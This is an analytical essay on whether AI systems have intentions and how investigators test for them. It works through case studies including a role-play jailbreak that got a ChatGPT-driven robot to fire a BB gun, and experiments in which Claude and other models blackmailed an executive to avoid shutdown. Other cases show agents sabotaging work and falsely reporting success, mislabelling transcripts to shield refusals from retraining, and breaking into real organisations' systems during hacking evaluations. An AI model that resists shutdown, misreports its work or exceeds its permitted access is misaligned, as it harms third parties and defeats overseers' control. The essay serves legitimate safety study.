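Puppets are also a problem for interpretationism. Suppose a man who hates children is controlling a robot by radio at a show, and he makes it follow them around the stage and kick at them. The hypothesis that the robot wants to kick the children predicts its movements very well, although only the man hates them. An interpretationist can reply that we should look at more of the robot's behaviour, because it stands still when the radio link is jammed. A harder case is an imaginary robot that has a stored response for every situation it could meet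 and behaves exactly like a murderous person without working anything out. The interpretationist has to accept that this robot has murderous intentions, which many people find absurd.

Those people tend to think that an intention must be a state inside the machine that represents the outcome and produces the movement because of what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. They go through several rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. On one kind of theory, for instance, a state represents a pedestrian if it carries information about whether one is there. On another, it represents a pedestrian if its function is to carry that information.

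Other philosophers set stricter conditions for calling an inner state a belief. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four: the state should generally be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, appear across different subjects, and help to produce the system's behavior. The last condition matters most after an accident. Engineers might find a pattern in a delivery robot's software that is active whenever a person is ahead. If nothing that controls the wheels uses that pattern, the man's presence was not the reason the robot drove at him.

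Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if a person wrote what large language models write, we would assume that the person wanted to give a helpful answer. He asks whether the same is true of the models and, if so, exactly which actions they are performing. For example, a model that writes "I am going to hurt you" might be making a threat or continuing a story in which somebody makes one.

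The third view is that current machines have no intentions at all. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, treat a language model as a prediction program that produces text on request. If it produces a false list of crimes by a real man, they think it makes no sense to ask whether it acted out of malice, and they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. They mostly assume, rather than argue, that the machine has no intentions. The best-known argument comes from the philosopher John Searle, who held that any meaning in a computer's states comes from the people who designed it, much as the meaning of ink on a page comes from the writer.

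Gervais and Nay reply that it has never mattered in law whether an intention is borrowed. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, and in a well-known American case, a man who said he had sold his farm as a joke had to complete the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. This is a fair point about law, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument about minds.

Ayres and Balkin want courts to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They see little reason to be more lenient, because courts ask what a speaker actually intended mainly to protect people who might otherwise be afraid to speak, and a program has no such fear. The presumption would make it easier to hold a company accountable, but it wouldn't help an engineer find out what went wrong, because it counts every foreseeable side effect as something the program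 was trying to do.

The philosophical dispute matters less to most investigations than one might expect. Interpretationists and their critics disagree about the robot with a stored response for everything, but nobody can build that robot. With a real robot, both would want to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes as it should if the robot had the supposed aim, though the critics would also want to look inside. Someone who denies that machines have intentions can run the same tests and describe the results in terms of what the system tends to bring about.

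### Goal, means and side effect

A test of this kind needs to separate three ways an agent can cause harm. If a saboteur retrains a café robot so that it is rewarded only when people fall over, and it then trips a waiter, the fall is the robot's goal.

An agent can also harm someone as a means to its goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that fetches coffee and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If it shoves a technician away from the switch and he breaks a finger, the broken finger did not help it deliver the coffee, but it did need him out of the way.

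Suppose the same robot takes a corner fast and spills hot coffee on a woman coming the other way. Its software had predicted that a spill was likely. The scald is a foreseen side effect, because scalding her did not help deliver the coffee and the robot would have taken the corner just as fast with nobody there.

In ordinary speech, the robot intended the waiter's fall and the shove, but not the scald. The scald is still unacceptable, because a robot that will burn people to save four seconds is dangerous, and the law sometimes treats a practically certain side effect as intended. But the remedies differ. Engineers can prevent scalds by penalizing spills, whereas the shove suggests that the robot will treat anyone who tries to stop it as an obstacle.

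### Testing for intention

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turned the distinction into a calculation. The calculation uses a causal model, the probabilities the agent assigns to different situations, and a utility, which is a number for how much the agent values each outcome.

In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, so his death is worth 100 to Louis. Sibella's death is worth nothing to him. To test whether Louis intended a death, the analyst assumes it will happen whatever he does and asks whether some other act would then be at least as good for him as planting the bomb. If Rufus is going to die anyway, Louis does just as well by staying at home, so he intended Rufus's death. He did not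 intend Sibella's, because he still gains 100 by planting the bomb even if she is going to die anyway.

This calculation gives the wrong answer if Louis wants both of them dead and each death is worth 50 to him. He would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus's death were fixed, and to kill Rufus if hers were, so by this calculation he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst fix several outcomes together, provided that no smaller group of them would be enough to keep him from planting the bomb. Fixing both deaths removes his reason to plant it, so he intended both.

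A harder problem is that the answer can depend on how the analyst divides up the events. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the bystander intended the collision but not the death, but if it has a single variable for the death, he intended the death. A robot maker's lawyer could therefore argue that the robot intended only to "make contact". Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people may disagree about the right model, but they sensibly suggest using the single variable when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. For a robot, the equivalent question is whether its software ever predicts the collision without the death.

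Ward and colleagues found another fault in the 2018 definition. Suppose a video app tries to maximise viewing time, and its best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with the app running, which the app cannot influence. On the 2018 definition, the app intends the user to "watch" only by falling asleep. Their own definition removes this result. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as well off doing something else that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would have had no reason to light the fire if he had been guaranteed the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit it if the car had been certain to be wrecked anyway, so he did not intend to wreck the car.

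An agent's utilities can't be observed directly, so a second version of the test relies on behaviour alone. The tester arranges for the outcome to happen regardless of what the agent does, then watches whether the agent acts differently. The two versions provably agree for an agent that always picks the best action however its surroundings change. No real system always does so, so in practice the test gives evidence of intention rather than proof.

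In one example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

The testers also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Instructed to make the user say "banana", it gave hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple", so it was trying to elicit that particular word. In another exchange, it translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the testers added a line in which the user claimed to know already how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to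 make explosives. But it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the new line named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have made it more cautious. Either way, the added line did more than guarantee the outcome, which is a risk whenever a tester edits the text that a language model reads.

### A robot hits a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, proposes a measure for use after an accident. It compares what the agent did with what it could have done. The analyst builds a model of the scene and works out three probabilities of a collision: the highest that any policy could produce, the lowest, and the one that the agent's own policy produces. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.) The gap between the highest and the lowest is the agency, which measures how much the agent could affect the result. The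 intention quotient is the agent's position within that gap:

intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian on an icy pavement, and an investigator examines two moments before the collision.

| Moment | Highest | Lowest | This robot | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On dry ground | 90% | 10% | 70% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
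| On the ice | 95% | 85% | 94% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The second quotient looks like strong evidence of intention, but by then the robot could hardly have avoided him. The method therefore weights each quotient by its agency, which gives (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.90, or about 0.77. The average agency is 0.45. In his own trial, Cano Córdoba required an agency of at least 0.5 to find evidence either way. Above that minimum, he took a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. The robot's quotient is high enough, but it had too little control to support either conclusion, so the investigator has to run the scene again with less ice.

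His trial with a simulated car went much the same way. The car hit a pedestrian on a wet road after a parked truck had blocked its view. At first the quotient was 0.73 and the agency only 0.18. He then varied the puddle, the truck and the pedestrian's caution, and after 20 variations the figures had risen to 0.84 and 0.50, enough for a finding of intention. The finding was correct, since he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could. In a comparison of three drivers, this one scored 0.86 and a cautious one scored 0.14. A reckless one that ignored pedestrians was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and the method had reached no verdict. He built all three by hand, so the trial shows that the method can work, but not how often it would be right about a real car.

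The measure also doesn't account for what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba describes a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, so it speeds only in slow zones, as if on purpose. He replies that this is as bad for other road users as deliberate speeding. That is true, but the way to fix the car is to replace its sign reader.

It also does not distinguish a goal from a side effect. A robot whose shortest route runs through a bus queue might hit people about as often as one that was trying to hit them, and score about as high. The test from Ward and colleagues can separate the two. Suppose that in a simulation a cyclist is about to knock the pedestrian down whatever the robot does. A robot that wanted him knocked down no longer has a reason to drive at him, but a robot in a hurry drives on because braking would still lose it time.

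### Measuring "functional intentionality"

A 2026 proposal sets aside particular acts and scores the whole system. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, call it the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators give the system tasks, interrupt and distract it, and score its behaviour from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- Purpose: whether it keeps to a stable objective.
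- Foresight: whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
- Volition: whether it starts things without a prompt.
- Temporal commitment: whether it sticks to a plan over time and after interruptions.
- Coherence: whether its steps and explanations fit together.

The average of the five scores puts the system in one of five levels, from level 0 (below 1) to level 4 (3.6 and above). A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer has an estimated score of about 3.0, the bottom of level 3. At that level, the paper recommends that the lawyer approve the key clauses. Designers can lower a score on purpose, for example by giving the system less memory or a shorter planning horizon.

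Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system might behave differently when someone is evaluating it. Averaging the scores is also a problem. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, the same as one that scores 3 on four dimensions and 4 on the fifth. Both are classed as level 3, even though the first anticipates nothing and so could not have intended any distant consequence of its actions.

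The test leaves out consciousness and the system's inner workings by design. It also leaves out what the system's objectives are, so a devoted nurse and a devoted poisoner could get the same score. These omissions are reasonable because the test is meant for deciding in advance how much supervision a system needs. After an injury, it is mostly useful for ruling things out. A show robot replaying a stored kick would score near the bottom, so there would be no need to investigate whether it had a motive for hurting the child.

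### Same intention, different motive

Louis's motive for killing Rufus was the inheritance, but the model described above records only that the death is worth 100 to him. Suppose a second bomber has hated Rufus since they were at school and also values his death at 100. The calculation then shows that both men intended to kill Rufus, but it doesn't distinguish their motives. To do that, the analyst has to add the inheritance as a separate variable, because Louis would not plant the bomb if somebody gave him the money, while the other man would plant it regardless.

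Two robots can cause the same harm with the same intention but different motives. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster posing as the manufacturer phones an elderly woman, asks for her bank details and tells her to post her household robot back for repair. The robot knocks the phone out of her hand and bruises her wrist. The same call to another woman ends the same way. When engineers simulate both scenes but have the line go dead just before the blow, neither robot strikes. Both robots therefore meant to end the call, and the bruises were side effects. But one was protecting a woman's savings, and the other was avoiding being sent away. The first may only need a gentler way of interrupting, while the second might resist its own repair.

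More tests could separate the possible motives. The engineers could stage a genuine recall, which threatens the robot's place in the house but not the woman's money, and then a fraud in which nobody asks for the robot. This is the same procedure one step further back, and it works when the motive is an outcome that a tester can add or remove without changing anything else. It fails if the robot can tell a staged call from a real one, or if the new wording changes what the robot is trying to do, as may have happened with the C-4 request.

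Some different motives also produce the same behaviour in every test the engineers think to run. Suppose the robot has instructions to play a loyal bodyguard. It may protect the woman's savings because the character would do so, or because its training gave it a lasting aim of protecting her. In either case, it will knock the phone away from every fraudster as long as those instructions stay in place.

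## Harm done while playing a role

In December 2025, the YouTube channel InsideAI released a video in which a robot seemed to hurt a man because he had given it a role to play. The presenter, Jason Howell, had armed a humanoid robot named Max with a BB gun, which fires small pellets. ChatGPT supplied Max's words. The robot's body was apparently a Unitree G1, the model that probably kicked the boy in Urumqi, according to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*.

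Howell first invited Max to shoot him as payback for months of hard work. Max laughed and said it didn't want to. He then said he was about to switch off all AI for good, including Max, unless it shot him. Max replied that it couldn't answer hypothetical questions and that its safety features stopped it from harming him. Howell asked several times whether there was any way around them, and Max said there was none. Finally, he asked it to play a robot that wanted to shoot him. Max cheerfully agreed, cocked the gun and shot him in the chest. Lam (2025) reported in *AI-powered humanoid robot shoots human after being persuaded* that the pellet startled Howell but did not injure him.

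Much about the shot remains unclear. PC Gamer reports that a person was "helping to send commands" without interfering with the AI's instructions, but neither PC Gamer nor Lam explains what that help involved. ChatGPT may have issued a command to fire that software carried out. Or it may only have agreed to play the game, and a person took that as the cue to press a button, in which case a person shot Howell. A cut in the footage could also hide a delay, or several earlier takes in which Max at most made threats. One viewer quoted in NDTV's *YouTuber's AI Robot Safety Test Turns Shocking* was struck by how instantly the robot fired. That speed fits a stored movement triggered by a button at least as well as it fits a decision by a language model. Another viewer asked whether the AI knew that the gun fired pellets, but the reports don't reveal what anyone had told ChatGPT about the gun.

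### The character and the model behind it

Suppose ChatGPT did send the command to fire. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of why a language model might refuse a request and then grant it while playing a role. To turn a language model into a chatbot, a company puts a description of a helpful assistant before each conversation, so that the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. But the conversation soon adds to that description or overrides it, so a user can steer the model into a different role, sometimes without meaning to. The training text includes many novels and film scripts, where an AI that attacks people to save itself is a familiar character.

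Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the character an AI plays from the program that produces it. The character can appear to have beliefs and goals, to the extent that the performance is convincing. The program has none of its own, so they describe it as "role-play all the way down", with no schemer behind the scenes playing the characters for its own purposes.

They compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object doesn't normally pick one. It gives consistent answers, and if the player makes it regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. In the same way, the model never settles on a single character, and many characters remain compatible with what it has written. On this view, Max's refusals fit both a robot that would never shoot anyone and one that would shoot as soon as somebody found the right words.

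Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing models trained only to predict text, and they were unsure how far their account applied after the further training that commercial chatbots receive. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the account to those chatbots. They think a model first learns to produce a huge range of characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. It makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals, as people talk about Hamlet's, without assuming that the model itself has goals.

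They are unsure whether this is the whole story. The model might be like an operating system that runs characters but has no goals of its own. At the other extreme, it might have alien goals and only pretend to be the Assistant. Or one character might be playing another, as an actor plays Hamlet.

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user is about to flip a coin. Heads means a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails means a task it dislikes, such as planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's sentence, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the same model before its later training was roughly even-handed. The preference therefore affected the user's words, which is some evidence against the view that only the Assistant has preferences. But they don't think their evidence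 as a whole favours any of these views by much.

The differences would matter for Max. If the villain replaced the Assistant, whatever had refused to shoot was gone when the gun fired. If the Assistant was playing the villain, the character that had just promised not to hurt Howell still controlled the arm and fired anyway. The second case seems worse, yet it is the one people have in mind when they excuse a robot because it was only acting.

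### "It was only playing a part"

The excuse can be written as a short argument:

1. The agent was only playing a part.
2. Someone who plays a part does not intend what the character intends.
3. So the agent did not intend any harm.

The claim about intentions is true of ordinary acting, because a performer doesn't acquire a character's intentions by playing the character. If an actor playing a murderer fires what he believes is a blank, but the round is live and kills his colleague, he didn't intend to kill her. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a performer can have harmful intentions of his own while playing a part. If the actor checks the gun before the scene, sees the live round, and fires at her on cue, he intends to shoot her.

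A footballer who lunges for the ball and breaks the goalkeeper's leg may have intended only to score. But a boxer intends to hit his opponent in the face, because that is how he wins. He is excused because his opponent agreed to the fight and its rules, not because the blow was unintended. Playing football does not excuse a footballer who stamps on an opponent lying on the ground.

The first premise also depends heavily on the word "only". In J. L. Austin's essay *Pretending* (1958), a party guest has to pretend to be a hyena. He gets down on all fours, laughs hideously and bites a fair-sized piece out of another guest's calf. Saying that he was only pretending won't excuse him, because the injury is real. But Austin points out that the bite doesn't make the guest a real hyena either; he is a person who has behaved far worse than a party game allows.

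Austin was arguing with another philosopher, Errol Bedford, who held that a man who puts on a show of anger and then assaults someone is no longer pretending. Austin thought the man might still be pretending, since some real violence could be just what he needs to convince people. If Austin is right, the shot doesn't prove that Max's politeness had been hiding murderous intent, but the shot was still real even though it was part of a game.

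Austin also distinguishes pretending to do something from doing it as part of a pretence. Someone who pretends to bite a calf stops short of biting it. But a man who poses as a window cleaner to look over the valuables inside really does clean the windows. Max could have pretended to shoot by raising the gun and shouting "bang". It could even have played the part without touching the gun, because a robot can want to shoot someone without doing it. Instead it fired a real pellet as part of a pretence, though its wish to shoot may have been make-believe.

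The philosopher Kendall Walton analyses make-believe in terms of props. In one of his examples, children agree that tree stumps are bears, so a stump hidden in the bushes counts as a bear in their game. A child who runs into it still hits a real stump and bruises her shin. The BB gun was likewise a prop in Max's game, but it was still a working gun.

A language model can cross this line very easily. It can harmlessly write a story in which a robot fires a gun, but if the surrounding program treats a sentence from that story as a command, a real arm moves. An investigator would want to see the model's exact output. If ChatGPT wrote a stage direction and InsideAI's software treated it as a command, then the model was pretending and the software fired the gun. If ChatGPT sent a properly formed command to the arm, it is much harder to say that the model only pretended.

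It is also unclear whether a language model can pretend at all. Bayne (2003), in *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending*, suggests that a pretender disguises something real, while an actor tries to make something unreal believable. Max was hiding nothing from Howell, who had suggested the part himself, so acting is the closer comparison. But actors know that they are acting. Elizabeth Anscombe, who replied to Austin, described even a plain pretender as someone who "unreflectively knows that he is pretending" (quoted in *Marching, boxing, pretending*). Nobody has shown that anything in Max knew that Max was acting or pretending.

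Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that "pretending" is the right word for a system with no identity of its own beneath its roles. If they are right, it is harder to excuse such a system on the grounds that it was only playing a role. People forgive an actor who hurts someone with a faulty gun because the person playing the murderer meant no harm. A system with no identity apart from its roles has no separate intentions that could be innocent.

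The role-playing excuse is valid only as a warning that a villain's lines are poor evidence of a lasting wish to hurt people. An engineer deciding whether to let Max interact with anyone else should look for better evidence.

### What the request shifts to the user

Unlike an order, a request to play a part leaves the agent to work out what the part involves. How much violence the request invites depends on the setting. Austin remarks that if Nero ordered someone in the arena to pretend to be a hyena, it might be unwise not to take a real bite. Howell had already invited Max to shoot him and then demanded it, so when he asked it to play a robot that wanted to shoot him, firing was a fairly natural reading of the request, which was close to an instruction.

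That shifts a good deal of responsibility to the user. Howell chose the part, the target and the moment, and after so many refusals he must have known he was trying to get around a safeguard. Criminal law has a doctrine, the innocent agent, for people who commit crimes through someone who is not guilty. A child who gets scratched after asking a household robot to play a dragon bears almost no responsibility.

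But others share responsibility with the user. According to PC Gamer, people have used the role-play trick since they first started experimenting with language models. Anyone who connects such a model to a gun and the company that sells access to the model can therefore expect somebody to try it. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, Howell's request, the loaded gun and the link between the model and the arm each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the robot would not have shot him if any one of them had been missing.

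Howell was also the person who got shot, and he had asked to be. A bruise from the pellet would still have been a harm, even though he consented. But consent can remove the wrong, because someone who freely accepts a risk he understands can't complain that others exposed him to it.

Consent covers only what the person agreed to. Howell accepted a pellet in the chest, but perhaps not one in the eye. If someone had secretly swapped the BB gun for a real pistol, his invitation would not have counted as consent to a bullet. The shot startled him, so he may also have expected Max to refuse again, and agreeing to a test is not quite the same as agreeing to every possible result. Many legal systems also won't accept consent as a defence to killing someone or, outside sport and surgery, to seriously injuring them.

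If the pellet had hit a camera operator standing next to Howell, his consent would have been irrelevant, because he could not consent for her. A worse case would be a customer in a bar asking the security robot to play a bouncer who can't stand the man in the red coat, and the robot shoving the man to the floor. The workings of the model may be exactly the same as in Howell's case, but this time the robot has hurt somebody who never agreed to play, and the customer has used a game to get the man assaulted. Shanahan and colleagues similarly point out that a user tricked by an agent into sending real money to a real bank account would take little comfort in learning that the agent was playing a role.

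An investigator can determine whether the person who was hurt had consented without knowing the robot's motive. That requires finding out what the person knew and agreed to, which is usually easier than establishing the motive.

### The blackmail experiments

An agent may also play a role that nobody assigned it. This is one explanation for the results of experiments that Anthropic, Claude's developer, published in 2025. Palat describes the main experiment in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company called Summit Bridge and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut Claude down and was having an affair. Claude often threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, doing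 so in up to 96% of runs in some versions of the experiment. Anthropic tested 16 models in total and found that other companies' models had the same problem, according to Willison in *Agentic Misalignment*.

Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, wrote that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get this result, in a thread that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. The team made the chief executive unreachable, had employees appeal to another manager and fail, and gave the replacement an imminent deadline. Prompts the team had tuned on a Claude model then worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Some models used the secret in other ways. Claude sometimes emailed Johnson's wife, and Google's Gemini sent the evidence to the whole company. In a separate scenario, agents cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved a man's life.

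The researchers also asked Claude whether it thought the scenario was real or a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs in which it concluded the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was a test. Lynch took this to mean that models seem to behave worse when they think nobody is watching.

These figures count against the simplest version of the role-play explanation. If Claude had been knowingly playing along with a fiction, it should have blackmailed Johnson more often when it thought the scenario was a test. But characters in a thriller believe that their world is real, so Claude could have written that the scenario was real as part of the role. The researchers also sorted the runs by what Claude wrote, rather than assigning it a belief at random, so something else about a run might have led to both the statement and the blackmail. The same doubts apply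 to agents that said they believed they were in a simulation.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that such experiments show much less than the headlines suggest. They compare the experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes, in which researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. In the blackmail study, the story blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. The study shows that a model can write a blackmail threat, but not how often one would do so in an ordinary office. They also suspect that the results seem alarming largely because the plot is menacing. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might also waver between conflicting goals without anyone seeing it as a threat to humanity.

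They also compare the agent to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster and kneecaps his rivals on stage has not revealed his own desires, and the performance doesn't predict what he will do at home. This is a fair point about prediction, but the actor injures no one, whereas an agent with a working email account would send a real threat to a real person in Kyle Johnson's position.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist called the research unserious. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the company didn't want Claude to blackmail people even in unrealistic scenarios. He accepted that the behaviour probably came from the model predicting text, which nearly concedes the role-play explanation, but he did not think this made it acceptable. Nostalgebraist then wrote more realistic versions of the scenario that gave a well-meaning AI less reason to worry about its replacement. Claude Opus 4 still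 very often schemed to preserve itself. Nostalgebraist had expected the opposite, which makes this result stronger evidence than most of the arguments on either side.

It is less clear how much the behaviour depended on small details. One tester traced the self-preservation to a single line in the prompt about the agent's ability to keep pursuing its goals, but Lynch said the behaviour persisted without that line.

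The critics are right that the 96% figure does not predict what agents will do in offices, but coercion by an agent also happens outside laboratories. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent known as MJ Rathbun. After a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

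### Stories about evil AI

In May 2026, Anthropic gave its own explanation of the blackmail, based largely on role-play. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) concluded that the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools, so the model had little relevant training to draw on when it faced the Summit Bridge emails. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, with an AI that turns on people. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the name helped keep it in its trained character.

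The researchers then trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell even though the stories were not about blackmail. A larger set, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) makes the finding sound simpler than the evidence suggests. Training on better stories helped, as the explanation from fiction predicted, but a remedy can work without showing what caused the problem. Other remedies also worked. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a person with an ethical dilemma, with no stories, reduced misbehaviour to about 1% on a set of similar tests. Fiction is a plausible cause, but gaps in the safety training seem to matter at least as much.

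Palat reports that a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, never attempted blackmail in the same evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, which makes the result less impressive. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only other released model trained this way, also scored near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models without that training.

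If this explanation is right, the blackmail case has no equivalent of Howell, because no user suggested the role. The model learned it from its training text, and later training failed to rule it out, so the developer bears much more responsibility.

### New failures in 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for further failures in simulated workplaces in the summer of 2026 and found four kinds. Agents secretly sabotaged work, helped a user hide fraud, falsely labelled other models' behaviour, and coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers distinguish harmful compliance, where a model does something bad because a user asked, from cases where it acts on a motivation of its own. GPT-5.5, for example, altered company records to protect a dishonest founder in 13 of 20 runs. This is harmful compliance, because the founder's requests are enough to explain it.

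The sabotage is harder to classify. The researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro in its instructions that it had spent two months on a research project and become the team's informal technical leader. Old messages showed it objecting to an experiment and a manager overruling it. All of this history was invented. In one run, Gemini replaced a file so that the experiment would do nothing, reported success, and confessed only when the manager asked direct questions. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. The researchers had given Gemini a character with a grievance, so role-play is still a good explanation. Gemini wrote in 12 of the runs that it might be in a test, but it sabotaged the work secretly about as often in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8).

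The false labels came from an experiment that did not use a dramatic office scenario. Models read transcripts in which another AI refused an instruction, and had to say whether that AI had complied. The right answer was always no. Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4% of the time when the prompt said that transcripts marked "no" would be used to train future models out of such refusals, and 3.3% of the time when it said this about transcripts marked "yes". The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from what the prompt said about the consequences of each answer. This is consistent with the model trying to protect the refusals.

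A character who stands up for its principles might do the same. But according to Marks and colleagues, that character is the Assistant, which Claude plays in nearly every conversation. Calling the false labels role-play therefore gives an operator no reason to expect fewer of them.

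## How investigators find out why an agent acted

An agent's own words are poor evidence of why it acted, so investigators have to run experiments on it to learn more. The remedy depends on what they find. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. A simple filter on destructive commands should be enough if the model was confused, but not if it meant to escape the monitoring.

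Anthropic ran such experiments in the summer of 2026, after discovering that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. It published an explanation in July and abandoned much of it in September.

### Four intrusions

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can hack. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The target belongs to an invented company, and the machines normally have no connection to the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. The prompts also set no limits on where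 Claude could look.

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The search found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a fourth was discovered in August, and that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

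- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public library that programmers use, because it had read that someone at the fictional target would install a package of that name. Fifteen real systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security firms that scan new packages. Mythos 5 then used one firm's leaked credentials to get into its database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag on its assigned target, but it found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four separate runs, downloading user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleting an account.
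- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine switched itself off after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into another organisation's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It tried to quit seven more times. In between, it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

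The harm and its immediate causes were clear within days. Claude had entered strangers' systems, and it could reach them only because nobody had sealed the test environment. Establishing these facts did not require knowing what Claude was thinking.

### The first explanation and the second

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had stated in the prompt that there was no internet, such exercises often contain realistic details, and Claude repeatedly described the systems it met as simulated in its chain of thought. Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed, arguably with good reason, that the targets were part of the exercise. It saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This account combines two of the five explanations, instruction and mistaken belief. Even in July it did not fit every case, since Opus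 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real.

By the end of August, Anthropic was describing two faults in the models themselves in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), although it still thought that the set-up had contributed. The September assessment called these faults biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means reading the evidence selectively to justify what one is already doing. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep working at a task even when that could cause harm, which is looser than the word's legal and moral meaning. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

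It blamed the hurry to disclose. Anthropic had started its review on 23 July and published a week later. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* warns about this stage, when the company has the fastest access to the evidence but also strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle on a coherent story. A developer would much rather blame a badly configured network than a badly trained model. The September version is less flattering to Anthropic and so more credible on this point, though it also includes two claims in the company's favor, that the faults were severe forms of known ones and that newer models behave better.

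### Reading the model's reasoning

The July explanation came mostly from the chain of thought. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package in the real library would be a real attack and not okay. In the same passage, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise. In its reasoning over the whole run, it described the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time, did not address whether they were real 27% of the time, and clearly treated them as signs of the real internet about 1% of the time.

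At face value, that is an honest mistake. But the chain of thought can be incomplete, and Anthropic disclosed in August that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. It is unclear whether this affected the models behind the intrusions.

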